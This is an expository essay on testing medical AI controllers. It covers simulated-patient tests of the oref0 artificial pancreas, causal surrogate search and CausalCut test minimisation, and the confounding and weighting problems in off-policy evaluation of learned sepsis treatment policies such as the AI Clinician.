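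A good prediction under the recorded doses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because testing new settings changes the doses. In the equation above, glucose leaves the blood at the rate a + bI. If insulin stayed near 10 (in arbitrary units) throughout a record, a simulated patient with a = 0.010 and b = 0.0010 and another with a = 0.018 and b = 0.0002 would both have a rate of 0.020, so they would fit the record equally well. If a new setting doubles the insulin, the rates become 0.030 and 0.022. The first patient's glucose then falls much faster than the second's, and we can't tell from the record which one matches the real patient. Somers and colleagues saw a related problem in one record, where one of the ten fits had a far higher insulin sensitivity than the others, but that error was visible because the fit matched the record badly.

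### How an unrecorded meal biases the fit

The sensor records glucose automatically, but users have to enter their meals, and Somers and colleagues report that users did so inconsistently. An unrecorded meal raises glucose directly and also raises the insulin dose, because the algorithm reacts to the higher reading. The meal is therefore an unmeasured confounder of the effect of insulin on glucose.

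Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL. The person eats a snack that adds 60 mg/dL and doesn't record it, and the pump delivers two units in response. Glucose falls by 2 × 50 − 60 = 40 mg/dL. Because the record shows two units of insulin and no snack, a model fitted to it may give an estimate of only 20 mg/dL per unit.

A tester now tries a more aggressive setting, which gives this simulated patient three units at a glucose level of 180. The simulated level falls to an ideal 120, but the real person's level would fall to a life-threatening 30.

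The fit could also attribute the extra glucose to the liver or to a recorded meal. In each case, simulated glucose will tend to be too high for a given dose, so the test is more likely to miss an overdose than an underdose. Cleaning the data doesn't solve this, since an unrecorded snack looks the same in the data as two hours without food. A tester could at least add imaginary snacks of various sizes to the records, refit the simulated patients and check whether a controller setting still passes.

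### Three glucose targets

Somers and colleagues connected the 930 simulated patients to version 0.7.1 of oref0 and tried three targets common among OpenAPS users. They measured the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL over four hours.

| Insulin dosing | Target (mg/dL) | Mean time in range |
|---|---|---|
| None (simulated) | – | 63.08% |
| As recorded, 2014–2021 | Various | 73.57% |
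| oref0 0.7.1 (simulated) | 100 | 87.69% |
| oref0 0.7.1 (simulated) | 120 | 89.06% |
| oref0 0.7.1 (simulated) | 140 | 88.10% |

The paper identifies a glucose target of 140 as potentially unsafe. In one scenario with at least 60 grams of carbohydrate, this target sometimes allowed glucose to rise above the safe range. On average, however, 140 did slightly better than 100, and the largest difference between any two targets was about three minutes in four hours. The result concerns one simulated person after one large meal and doesn't show that 140 is unsafe in general.

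Time in range is also a crude measure of safety. Patients who received no insulin were still in range 63% of the time, mainly because most of them started there. The measure counts a minute at 60 mg/dL the same as one at 190, although the low value is usually more urgent.

Somers and colleagues conclude from the table that the newer version of oref0 is safer than the older ones. But the figure for the older versions comes from real people, while those for the new version come from simulated patients, who don't exercise or fall ill. This difference could account for some or all of the gain of roughly 15 percentage points. Running an old version on the same simulated patients would give a fair comparison.

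In another scenario all three targets did badly. The researchers traced the cause to the patient model, which had learned an implausibly low insulin sensitivity from a record with too little insulin data. The algorithm was giving insulin correctly, but the insulin had almost no effect on the simulated patient. The researchers could find this error because each constant in the model has a physical meaning. A neural network they had also tried as the patient model fitted the records less well and would have been much harder to inspect. The four-hour simulations still run well past the 80 minutes for which predictions were acceptable, and they include the half of the records that the prediction test left out.

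### Searching for failures with a causal surrogate

The patient model takes about 0.002 seconds to simulate four hours on its own, but 38.7 seconds with oref0 attached. Searching through thousands of scenarios is therefore slow, so testers often use a surrogate, a fast statistical model fitted to earlier runs, to decide which scenarios to simulate. CART and SAMOTA worked this way on driving software.

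An ordinary surrogate learns any correlation between inputs and failures, including accidental ones. *Causal Surrogate Models*, a doctoral thesis (Somers, 2025), uses a causal graph to restrict what its surrogate can learn. In the graph for the pancreas, the inputs are the glucose, carbohydrate and insulin in the body at the start. Each input has an arrow to the insulin that oref0 gives. The three inputs and the insulin given all have arrows to the highest and lowest glucose that follow.

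The method fits a separate regression for each arrow under test, using the cause, the effect and whatever variables the graph requires for adjustment. For example, earlier rounds of the search may have favoured scenarios that combine high carbohydrate with high starting glucose. The graph includes the search as a common cause of the inputs, so the regression for carbohydrate has to hold starting glucose and insulin fixed. It leaves out the highest glucose reached afterwards, which is a consequence of the dose.

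The tester also states the direction of each effect. More glucose or carbohydrate at the start should lead to more insulin from the pump, and more insulin already in the body should lead to less. At any input value x, the surrogate estimates the effect of a small change ε as

effect = E(Y | do(x + ε)) − E(Y | do(x − ε))

where Y is the insulin that oref0 gives. The search looks for the value of x at which this effect most strongly contradicts the expected direction, such as a point where more carbohydrate leads to less insulin. The full simulator then shows whether the scenario is actually dangerous. This is useful when nobody can specify the correct dose for a given patient but everyone agrees on which way it should change.

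Somers tested the method on 924 simulated patients, with up to 200 simulator runs for each. A failure was a glucose level below 50 or above 200 mg/dL. The full method alternates between the causal surrogate and an ordinary one. The table gives the number of patients for whom each method had found a failure:

| Simulator runs | Ordinary surrogate | Causal and ordinary, alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 142 | 140 |
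| 20 | 147 | 210 |
| 30 | 147 | 275 |
| 200 | 148 | 301 |

After 200 runs, the causal surrogate alone had found failures for 274 patients and random search for 49. The ordinary surrogate found easy failures quickly but then kept proposing scenarios with nearly the same starting glucose. The graph would not help a tester limited to ten runs, but with thirty runs it would let the tester find failures for almost twice as many patients.

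It is uncertain how much of the gain comes from adjusting for confounders. One surrogate is used to find predicted failures and the other to find effects in the wrong direction, and Somers did not test a version of the second without adjustment. As with CART, the initial inputs were random (300 scenarios for each patient), so there was little confounding to correct. Somers also removed one component model from both methods to save computing time, so the ordinary surrogate lacked a model it usually includes.

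The failures depend on the patient model, which generated the initial scenarios and determined whether glucose became dangerous. Somers excluded six patients whose glucose no dosing could have kept in range, mostly because of poor insulin data, but smaller errors of the same kind could remain. Even with a correct patient model, glucose above 200 after a large meal doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm is faulty.

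### Removing irrelevant steps from a failing test

Once a search has found a failure, an engineer needs to know what caused it. Many tests of physical systems come from fuzzing, in which software generates partly random sequences of commands and false sensor readings until the system fails. The resulting test may contain dozens of steps that did not contribute to the failure.

The existing greedy method removes one step, runs the test again and puts the step back if the failure has disappeared. It repeats this for each step, so a test with 20 steps takes 20 runs. *Causality-Driven Test Case Minimisation for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Foster, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalCut, which is meant to save runs by first estimating each step's effect from existing data. CausalCut extends causal testing software that a team with some of the same members had used on driving agents.

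Ordinary adjustment doesn't work here because the same variable can be affected by one action and influence the next. Suppose a test forces the pump to give several doses. The first dose contributes to hypoglycaemia by lowering glucose, so holding later glucose fixed would remove part of that dose's effect. But in the recorded runs, glucose also influences the next dose, so an analyst has to account for it when estimating the next dose's effect.

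CausalCut deals with this by weighting. For each step, it compares two strategies, the full test and the same test without that step. It assigns each recorded run to the strategy that the run starts out following, and discards the rest of the run from the moment it departs from that strategy. Departures aren't random, since a pump is more likely to give insulin when glucose is high. Each remaining run therefore receives the weight

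P(still following | fixed traits) / P(still following | fixed traits and readings so far)

where fixed traits are things like the patient's insulin sensitivity. If half of the runs with certain traits would still be following the strategy, but only a fifth of those that also had high glucose, a high-glucose run that is still following it counts as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 runs. It stands in for similar runs that dropped out.

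A regression then estimates the hazard ratio, the risk of failure at any moment under one strategy divided by the risk under the other. A ratio of 1 means that the step makes no difference. The algorithm has two phases:

1. It removes every step whose interval for the hazard ratio includes 1, as well as every step whose effect the data can't determine.
2. It runs the shortened test. If the failure no longer occurs, it restores the removed steps one at a time, starting with those that seem to matter most, and runs the test again after each until the failure returns.

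The second phase is essential because a step may affect the outcome even if its estimated effect isn't statistically significant. The weighted estimate is also an average over many runs, whereas the engineer wants to know whether this particular test would have failed without the step. Running the shortened test answers that counterfactual question more directly. A poor estimate therefore mostly wastes runs or leaves irrelevant steps in the test, and is unlikely to produce a shortened test that doesn't fail.

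### Results on the pancreas and the water plant

Foster and colleagues compared CausalCut with the greedy method on OpenAPS and on the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a small but fully working water purification plant. The plant produces up to 19 litres of drinking water a minute in six stages, with 36 sensors and 30 actuators, such as valves and pumps. Each stage has its own programmed controller. A bad sequence of commands can overflow a tank or burst a pipe, and running the plant costs up to $350 an hour.

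| System | Average gain in cost efficiency | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial pancreas | 17% | 96% |
| Water treatment plant | 2.8% | 83.3% |

CausalCut typically removed more than half of the irrelevant steps with fewer runs than the greedy method. The largest saving on a single test was 18 hours, or $6,300 at the plant's hourly cost, but this figure applies to the longest tests. The average gain at the plant was only 2.8%.

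The plant's data explain much of the difference between the two systems. They cover 11 days of continuous operation, both normal and under simulated attack, but some valves stayed open throughout. This violates positivity, so no analysis of those records can estimate the effect of closing such a valve. CausalCut failed to estimate an effect for more than half of the steps in the plant's tests.

Long tests make this problem worse. A test that specifies no dose, a small dose or a large dose at each of ten times is one of 59,049 possible sequences, so few recorded runs will follow it to the end. The method needs at least one run that follows each strategy until the failure or the end of the observation period, and an estimate based on only one or two such runs is unreliable. Existing data are therefore likely to be scarcest for the tests that take the most resources to repeat.

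Data for the pancreas were easier to produce because Foster and colleagues could use the equations from the earlier patient model. Collecting the runs for their evaluation still took about a month and $5,000 of computing time. In a simulation, the patient's insulin sensitivity is also known, so the analysis can adjust for it, whereas it would be a hidden confounder in records of real patients.

### Learned insulin controllers

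None of these three studies tests an insulin controller learned from data. The closest experiment, in Somers's thesis, tests Pylot, the neural-network driving system that CART also tested. According to the graph, none of the 16 test inputs should affect whether Pylot violates any of the six requirements. Pylot fails easily, and the alternating method found violations in only slightly fewer simulator runs than the ordinary surrogate. Starting from each of 30 random sets of data, it needed at most three runs, compared with four for the surrogate.

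The same methods could be applied to a learned insulin controller with few changes, since they only need its inputs and the doses it gives. The expected directions would be especially useful, because such a controller has no written rules to check. But its developers might well train it on simulated patients, which creates a risk that oref0 doesn't have. If the patient model understates insulin sensitivity, the controller will learn doses that are too large for real people, and those doses will pass a test on the same simulated patients. The testers would need simulated patients fitted to different records, and preferably built with different equations.

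## A learned sepsis treatment policy judged from hospital records

Developers of a learned insulin controller can test it on simulated patients. Researchers working on sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that follows an infection, had no simulator accurate enough to show the limits of safe dosing. They have therefore judged learned treatment policies mainly from the records of patients treated by doctors. This is off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a policy would perform from data recorded while someone else chose the actions.

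The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Both can keep a patient in shock alive, but too much fluid can cause breathing failure, and studies have linked high doses of vasopressors to heart problems and more deaths. Decades of research have not settled how much of each a given patient needs.

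### How the AI Clinician learned to dose

The developers trained the AI Clinician on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They cut each patient's record into four-hour steps and assigned each step's measurements to one of 750 clusters, which serve as patient states. They divided the doses of each of the two treatments into five levels, giving 25 possible actions at every step. The final reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and the reward at every earlier step is zero.

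The algorithm counts how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. It then calculates Q(s, a), the average reward to expect if a patient in state s receives action a now and the best available doses from then on:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, r is any reward received on reaching it, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. In each state, the policy recommends the action with the highest Q.

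The 2018 paper concluded that the policy chose better treatments on average than doctors did, according to *OVISS*, a review of a similar system published on The Bottom Line, a website about intensive care research. After critics objected, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that they had offered a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to dose patients. They also reported checking the model by simulating 2.5 million histories in which patients received the doctors' usual doses. In these simulations, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in the data.

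This check is weaker than it looks, because a table of how often one state followed another under the doctors' treatment should reproduce the doctors' death rate whether or not the treatments caused the outcomes. The formula requires P(s′ | s, do(a)) to predict the results of a different policy, but the records supply only P(s′ | s, a).

### Sicker patients get more treatment

The two probabilities differ mainly because doctors give the most treatment to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome.

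Suppose that 200 patients fall into the same recorded state, although half of them are much sicker than the rest, and that doctors at the bedside can tell the difference. The numbers are invented:

| Patients | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Very sick | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) |
| Less sick | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 8 of 80 die (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 die (33%) | 18 of 100 die (18%) |

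The high dose is better for both groups, but an algorithm given only the bottom row will choose the low dose for everyone. If all 200 patients received the low dose, 60 would die, compared with 45 if they all received the high dose.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found this bias against treatment in policies they trained on MIMIC-III (*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, 2021). They reduced it by giving more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome before they clustered the patients into states. Within the new states, the vasopressor doses that doctors had given to patients in shock and to other patients were more similar, which suggests that the states captured more of what the doctors were reacting to. This reweighting can't account for anything the database doesn't contain, such as how a patient looked to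 the doctor.

Even with the better states, the evaluation rated 69.9% of the doctors' actions as worse than the learned policy's choice, with 99% confidence. Yet it found no significant difference between the estimated value of the doctors' policy and that of giving almost no treatment, so its ratings are weak evidence that the doctors chose badly. The confidence intervals came from resampling the patients, which measures chance variation but not confounding. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that doctors who know more than the algorithm may achieve better outcomes than the learned policy, even if the doctors' policy has a lower estimated value.

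A failure of positivity can push a policy in the same direction. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained policies that tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very severe organ failure. Most such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data contained no comparable untreated patients, and therefore no evidence against leaving such patients untreated.

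The AI Clinician's developers guarded against this by allowing only doses that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the dose it recommends. That is enough to learn something about a single decision, but treating a patient in intensive care takes many. If doctors give the recommended dose 5% of the time, only one patient in 8,000 will receive it at three decisions in a row.

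### Importance sampling

Many off-policy evaluations, including that of the AI Clinician, rely on importance sampling, which extends inverse probability weighting to a sequence of decisions. Let H be a patient's full history of states and actions, and R the outcome. Under a policy π, the probability of that history is

P_π(H) = P(s_0) × Π_t π(a_t | s_t) P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

where Π_t means that the terms for all time steps are multiplied together. Now let π_b be the doctors' policy and π_e the policy under evaluation. If we divide the probability of H under π_e by its probability under π_b, the terms for the patient's starting state and response cancel, which leaves

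w(H) = Π_t π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

The mean outcome under the new policy is Σ_H P_e(H) R(H), which is the same as Σ_H P_b(H) w(H) R(H). An analyst can therefore estimate it from N patients whom doctors treated:

V = (1/N) Σ_n w_n R_n

The cancellation is valid only if there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that a patient in a given recorded state would respond to a dose in the same way regardless of who chose it or why. π_b must also be above zero for every dose the new policy might give (positivity).

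Take ten invented patients with two dosing decisions each, and a policy that recommends exactly one dose at each decision. Seven of the patients received some other dose at least once. The new policy would never have produced their histories, so their weight is zero. The remaining three are:

| Patient | Doctors' probability of the recommended doses | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, then 0.5 | 4 | Survived |
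| B | 0.5, then 0.5 | 4 | Died |
| C | 0.5, then 0.2 | 10 | Survived |

With R = 1 for survival, the estimate is (4 + 10)/10 = 1.4, or a survival rate of 140%. Over many repetitions such errors would average out, but a single evaluation may be far off. Weighted importance sampling, which was used for the AI Clinician, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ_n w_n R_n / Σ_n w_n

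This gives 14/18, or 78%. This estimate always lies within the range of possible outcomes, but it is somewhat biased in small samples. It still depends heavily on patient C. If C had died, the estimate would be 4/18, or 22%.

The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, uses the standard formula (Σ w)² / Σ w². For the ten patients, this gives 18²/(16 + 16 + 100), or about 2.5. The paper also cites a rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the actual one.

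### The patients who carry the weight

Gottesman and colleagues ran the calculation on real sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 750 states and 25 actions as in the AI Clinician. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in a test set had a weight above zero under the learned policy. The effective sample size can't exceed that number, so it was at most 0.65% of the test set. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a longer stay gives doctors more chances to depart from the policy's recommendations.

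The problem also affects policies that aren't unusual. Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state, and only 167 patients had received those actions at every step.

In one of their comparisons, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy. Only patients who had received neither remained in the estimate, and they were less ill to begin with. Jeter and colleagues, who criticized the AI Clinician, also found that giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' decisions.

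Komorowski and colleagues replied that this comparison was unfair because the estimate for a no-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients. They added that the AI Clinician can't be benefiting from the same bias, since on average it recommends higher doses of vasopressors than doctors do, though less fluid. This shows that their policy doesn't simply recommend doing nothing. But the weights are supposed to correct for differences in illness by counting the few very sick, untreated patients many times over. If the correction fails for one policy because such patients are absent or can't be identified, it may also fail for another. The direction of the error would be hard to predict.

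The AI Clinician's developers also validated its policy on records from a second group of hospitals. Such validation can show that a policy hasn't merely learned the peculiarities of one hospital, but it doesn't rule out confounding. Doctors elsewhere also treat the sickest patients most intensively, so the same confounding is likely to appear in both sets of records.

Some researchers avoid weighting and plot mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. The graph is often U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses agree. This shape is not strong evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues found it for random doses and for no treatment as well. Most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the graph, so the patients whose doses differed most from the recommendation were mainly those who had received very large doses,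 and they were the sickest.

### Estimates from a model of the outcome

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the extreme weights. It fits a model of Q for the policy under evaluation, which I will write as Q_e to distinguish it from the best achievable value. The analyst starts with a rough model and calculates a target for every recorded step,

target = r + γ Q_e(s′, π_e(s′))

where π_e(s′) is the dose the new policy would give in the next state. The analyst then refits the model to these targets and repeats the process until the values settle. The average of Q_e over the patients' starting states is the estimated value of the policy.

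A model-based estimate uses every recorded step, even if the doctor departed from the policy a few hours later. It therefore varies less than one from importance sampling, but it depends on how well the model predicts the value of doses that doctors rarely gave. Gottesman and colleagues found that such estimates can be badly wrong. On their scale, the doctors' treatment had a value of about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would reach about 50 if stays kept their usual length. Their model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require no deaths and stays roughly half as long.

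Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. For a single decision it is the average of

Q_e(s, π_e(s)) + w [R − Q_e(s, a)]

over the recorded patients. The first term is the model's prediction for the new policy. The second uses the weighted patients to correct the model's errors. For a series of decisions, the analyst applies the same correction from the last step back to the first. If either the model or the weights are right, the estimate is right in large samples. It can still be unstable in small ones, because the correction depends on the same weights, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out.

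Doubly robust estimation doesn't protect against hidden confounding. In the example of 200 patients, always giving the low dose has a true death rate of 30%, but importance sampling, a fitted model and the doubly robust method all estimate 18%. Half of the patients in the recorded state received the low dose, so importance sampling gives each of them a weight of 2 and estimates a death rate of 2 × 18/200 = 18%. The fitted model also predicts 18%, the death rate among recorded patients who received the low dose. Its errors average out among those patients, so the doubly robust correction is zero and the estimate stays at 18%.

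Agreement between methods therefore checks the statistics but not the causal assumption. This limit applies, for example, to *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model trained on doctors' decisions proposes doses and a separate model of long-term outcomes chooses among them. On MIMIC-III patients held out of training, the doubly robust estimate of the system's value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q-evaluation agreed. Drawing the candidate doses from doctors' usual practice should help with positivity, but it doesn't address reasons for treatment that nobody recorded.

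*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) acknowledges that doctors treating the MIMIC-III sepsis patients probably used information missing from the database. It adapts fitted-Q-iteration to allow for this hidden confounding, much as a sensitivity analysis does. Someone with clinical knowledge still has to judge how much confounding is plausible.

### Four hazardous decisions

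A policy's recommendations can also be checked against rules that doctors accept, without any estimate of survival. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician, following the AMLAS method. The team included some of the system's developers as well as safety engineers from York. From expert opinion and the medical literature, they defined four scenarios in which a dose is probably much too low or too high:

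| Hazardous decision | Decisions where it could occur | Times doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressors and little or no fluid despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressors despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

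They then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for every hazardous decision in the records. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. The totals, out of 984,269 decision points, were:

| Policy | Hazardous decisions | Share | Median estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% | 90 |

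(The doctors' decisions in the first table add up to 22,489. Some decisions may fall under more than one scenario.)

The retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous choices than doctors, or 2.6 fewer per thousand decisions. The original policy did better than doctors in three scenarios. The difference in the third row, which had 661 cases, was not significant. The significance test treats all decisions as independent, although many come from the same patient, so it probably overstates the certainty.

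Unlike the estimated values, these counts need no causal assumption. An engineer can put each recorded state into the policy, read off the dose, and count how often the policy breaks a rule. For a safety case, this is good evidence that retraining reduced a specified behaviour. But the counts come from the training data, and the penalty targeted the same scenarios that were counted, so they provide little evidence about hazards that nobody listed.

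Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions, so their study does not show whether the reduction would prevent harm. Some of the doctors' hazardous choices were probably deliberate. Doctors who left low blood pressure untreated tended to do so in patients with less organ failure, perhaps because those patients were otherwise fairly well. Patients with certain kinds of brain haemorrhage may need unusually high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues also expect that some dying patients remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them, and that this inflated the doctors' count of hazardous decisions and distorted what the policy learned. If many of the 2,560 avoided decisions were justified, avoiding them could do harm.

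The recorded states resulted from the doctors' treatment. If the AI Clinician were choosing the doses, different patients would have low blood pressure at different times, and the number of hazardous decisions could rise or fall. The count covers the policy's choices in situations that doctors created, so it does not measure how many hazardous decisions the policy would make on a ward, where its own choices would affect the situations that followed.

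A low count is also easy to obtain. A simple rule applied to the policy's output could block every dose on the list, which would bring the count to zero without improving the policy's other decisions. Such a rule might be a sensible precaution. The 18,929 remaining cases suggest that a penalty during training is a rather weak way to enforce a limit.

The estimated values are harder to believe than the counts. If Festor and colleagues kept the original reward of ±100, a value of 99.5 means that at most one patient in 400 would die. The doctors' value of 0 would mean that about half of their patients died, but the death rate in the AI Clinician's data was 22.5%. An off-policy evaluation should at least give the doctors a value that matches what happened to their patients. These figures don't seem to do that, so they can't support the conclusion that the safety constraints reduce performance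 only slightly.

### Choices that change the result

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations of sepsis policies on MIMIC-III for *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They varied the reward, the evaluation method and the learning algorithm, and included crude policies such as random doses for comparison. The table gives some of their results for a reward derived from an early-warning score of illness. Values closer to zero are better, and the doctors' recorded average was −4.39.

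| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Always the maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

The last four rows are policies from different reinforcement-learning algorithms. Weighted importance sampling ranks random dosing above the doctors and three of the four algorithms. The doubly robust estimates rank giving everyone the maximum dose second. Neither conclusion is credible. A policy that imitates doctors should also score about as well as they did, but the two scores are −0.36 and −4.39.

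The no-drug policy and batch-constrained Q-learning have identical values under importance sampling, probably because the same few untreated patients get most of the weight in both estimates. The deep Q-network scores highest in both columns, but of the learned policies in the table, its doses match the doctors' least often, so the records contain the least evidence about it.

The reward defines what "better" means. Komorowski and colleagues chose survival at 90 days on the grounds that treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output can worsen long-term survival. That seems the right goal, but it gives the algorithm only one piece of information, at the end of a long stay. Other teams add points for improvements during the stay, and the result then depends on how many points they add. In the system that The Bottom Line reviews, a patient earns one point for each hour survived and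 loses 20 for dying. On those two terms alone, a patient who dies after 44 hours scores the same as one who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours.

The random starting point used to group patients into states can change which treatment the policy recommends for the same patient. Gottesman and colleagues repeated a clustering into 100 states from different starting points, with the same data and learning algorithm. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

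Averaging the records over four-hour steps introduces another error, because it hides the order of causes and effects within each step. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at one o'clock, a doctor starts a vasopressor at half past, and the pressure recovers by three. The record for noon to four may show nearly normal pressure together with a vasopressor, as though the doctor had treated a patient who didn't need it.

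*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) measured the consequences in a simple navigation task and a widely used diabetes simulator, where a policy's true performance is known. Policies trained on records cut into fixed intervals did significantly worse once they were in control, and standard off-policy evaluation could miss the decline. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, explains that this happens because evaluation data cut up in the same way as the training data contain the same distortion.

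Shorter time steps may help. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that policies with one- or two-hour steps performed best overall, though the pattern varied with the learning set-up. Their comparison itself relies on off-policy evaluation. Shorter steps also mean more decisions per patient, so fewer patients receive treatment that matches a policy throughout.

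### Raising the lactate and watching the dose

A counterfactual clinical audit tests how a policy's recommended dose changes when a patient's recorded measurements are altered. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, used one to look for policies that had wrongly learned from dying patients' records to lower the dose as a patient gets worse. When doctors and families decide to stop life-prolonging treatment, staff may withdraw vasopressors from a patient who is deteriorating. If the data don't record that decision, the lower dose looks like ordinary treatment for a severely ill patient.

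The audit's main test concerns lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment in septic shock. For each test patient, Ren and Liao set lactate to the same value in all six four-hour steps and left everything else unchanged. They did this for 15 values, from two standard deviations below the mean to five above it, and calculated the average treatment intensity at each.

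They tested two models trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT imitates doctors, and its input includes the patient's earlier doses. Ren and Liao designed HCT-RL to avoid the problem. Its input is only the patient's condition, and it also learns from estimated outcomes.

| Measure | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting doctors' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Value from fitted Q-evaluation | 65.29 ± 1.10 | 63.43 ± 0.84 |
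| Change in treatment as lactate rises | Falls by about 15%, then partly recovers | Rises steadily by about 10% |

Standard measures favoured MedDT, but the difference in value was small. In the audit, MedDT reduced treatment as the patient appeared to get sicker. Another test compared a fall in blood pressure alone with a fall accompanied by rising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL raised the vasopressor dose more steeply in the second case, as a doctor would. MedDT responded almost identically in both cases, and on newer records from the same hospital (MIMIC-IV) it recommended lower doses for the patients with more signs of shock.

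This is the same idea as the tests of expected direction for the insulin pump. Because Ren and Liao set the lactate themselves, the experiment shows its effect on the software's dose without confounding. Fitted Q-evaluation only estimates how the dose would affect a patient.

The cause of MedDT's failure is less certain than the failure itself. Ren and Liao attribute the failure to withdrawn care, but they did not test this directly by retraining the model without patients who had moved to comfort care. Holding the earlier doses fixed may also have contributed. A patient with a day of very high lactate would normally have received more treatment during that day, so MedDT was given combinations of lactate and past doses that rarely occur. The measure of intensity combines fluids and vasopressors, so the lactate result does not establish the abstract's claim that vasopressors in particular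 fell. MedDT and HCT-RL also differ in their inputs, training and use of outcomes, so the comparison can't identify which difference made HCT-RL behave better.

The lactate and blood-pressure results come from one training run per model, and Ren and Liao say that variation between runs needs more study. They present the audit as a screen that a policy must pass before use, not as evidence that the policy improves survival. That seems the right role for it, because a policy that always moves the dose in the correct direction could still give twice as much as the patient needs.

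### Testing on new patients

Liu and colleagues regard a randomised trial as the gold standard for any treatment guideline that comes out of such work. The evaluations of the AI Clinician described above are all retrospective, and Festor and colleagues call for further retrospective validation before testing in the field.

Some studies have examined how doctors respond to the advice, including *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which presents a tool for clinicians based on the AI Clinician, and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). Doctors' reactions matter because the intervention on a real ward would be to show a recommendation, which the doctor may reject. The effect of giving advice can differ greatly from the effect of following it, and neither effect can be inferred from how readily doctors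 accept the advice.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* also quotes an estimate that models like the AI Clinician could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. A fall that large would be surprising, because blood pressure is one of the main things that fluids and vasopressors change, and Komorowski and colleagues note that randomised trials of different blood-pressure targets in sepsis found no difference in mortality.

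The more recent system reviewed by The Bottom Line addresses a narrower question, when to start vasopressin as a second drug in patients already receiving a vasopressor. Kalimouttou and colleagues, who published it in *JAMA* in 2025, trained the policy on 3,608 patients and evaluated it on 10,845 others. Patients whose doctors started vasopressin when the policy would have had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

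According to the study's sensitivity analysis, a hidden confounder could explain the whole result if it were associated with both the treatment and the outcome by a factor of about 1.46. A confounder could easily be that strong in intensive care. The Bottom Line lists several things that doctors consider but that were missing from the policy's data, including heart scans and how quickly colour returns to the skin after pressure. The review also suggests that reinforcement learning can avoid confounding better than an ordinary observational study because it is more flexible. That may be true for recorded measurements that change over time, but not for a heart scan that is missing from the data. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had not shown a significant reduction in deaths, though they did not test this policy's timing.

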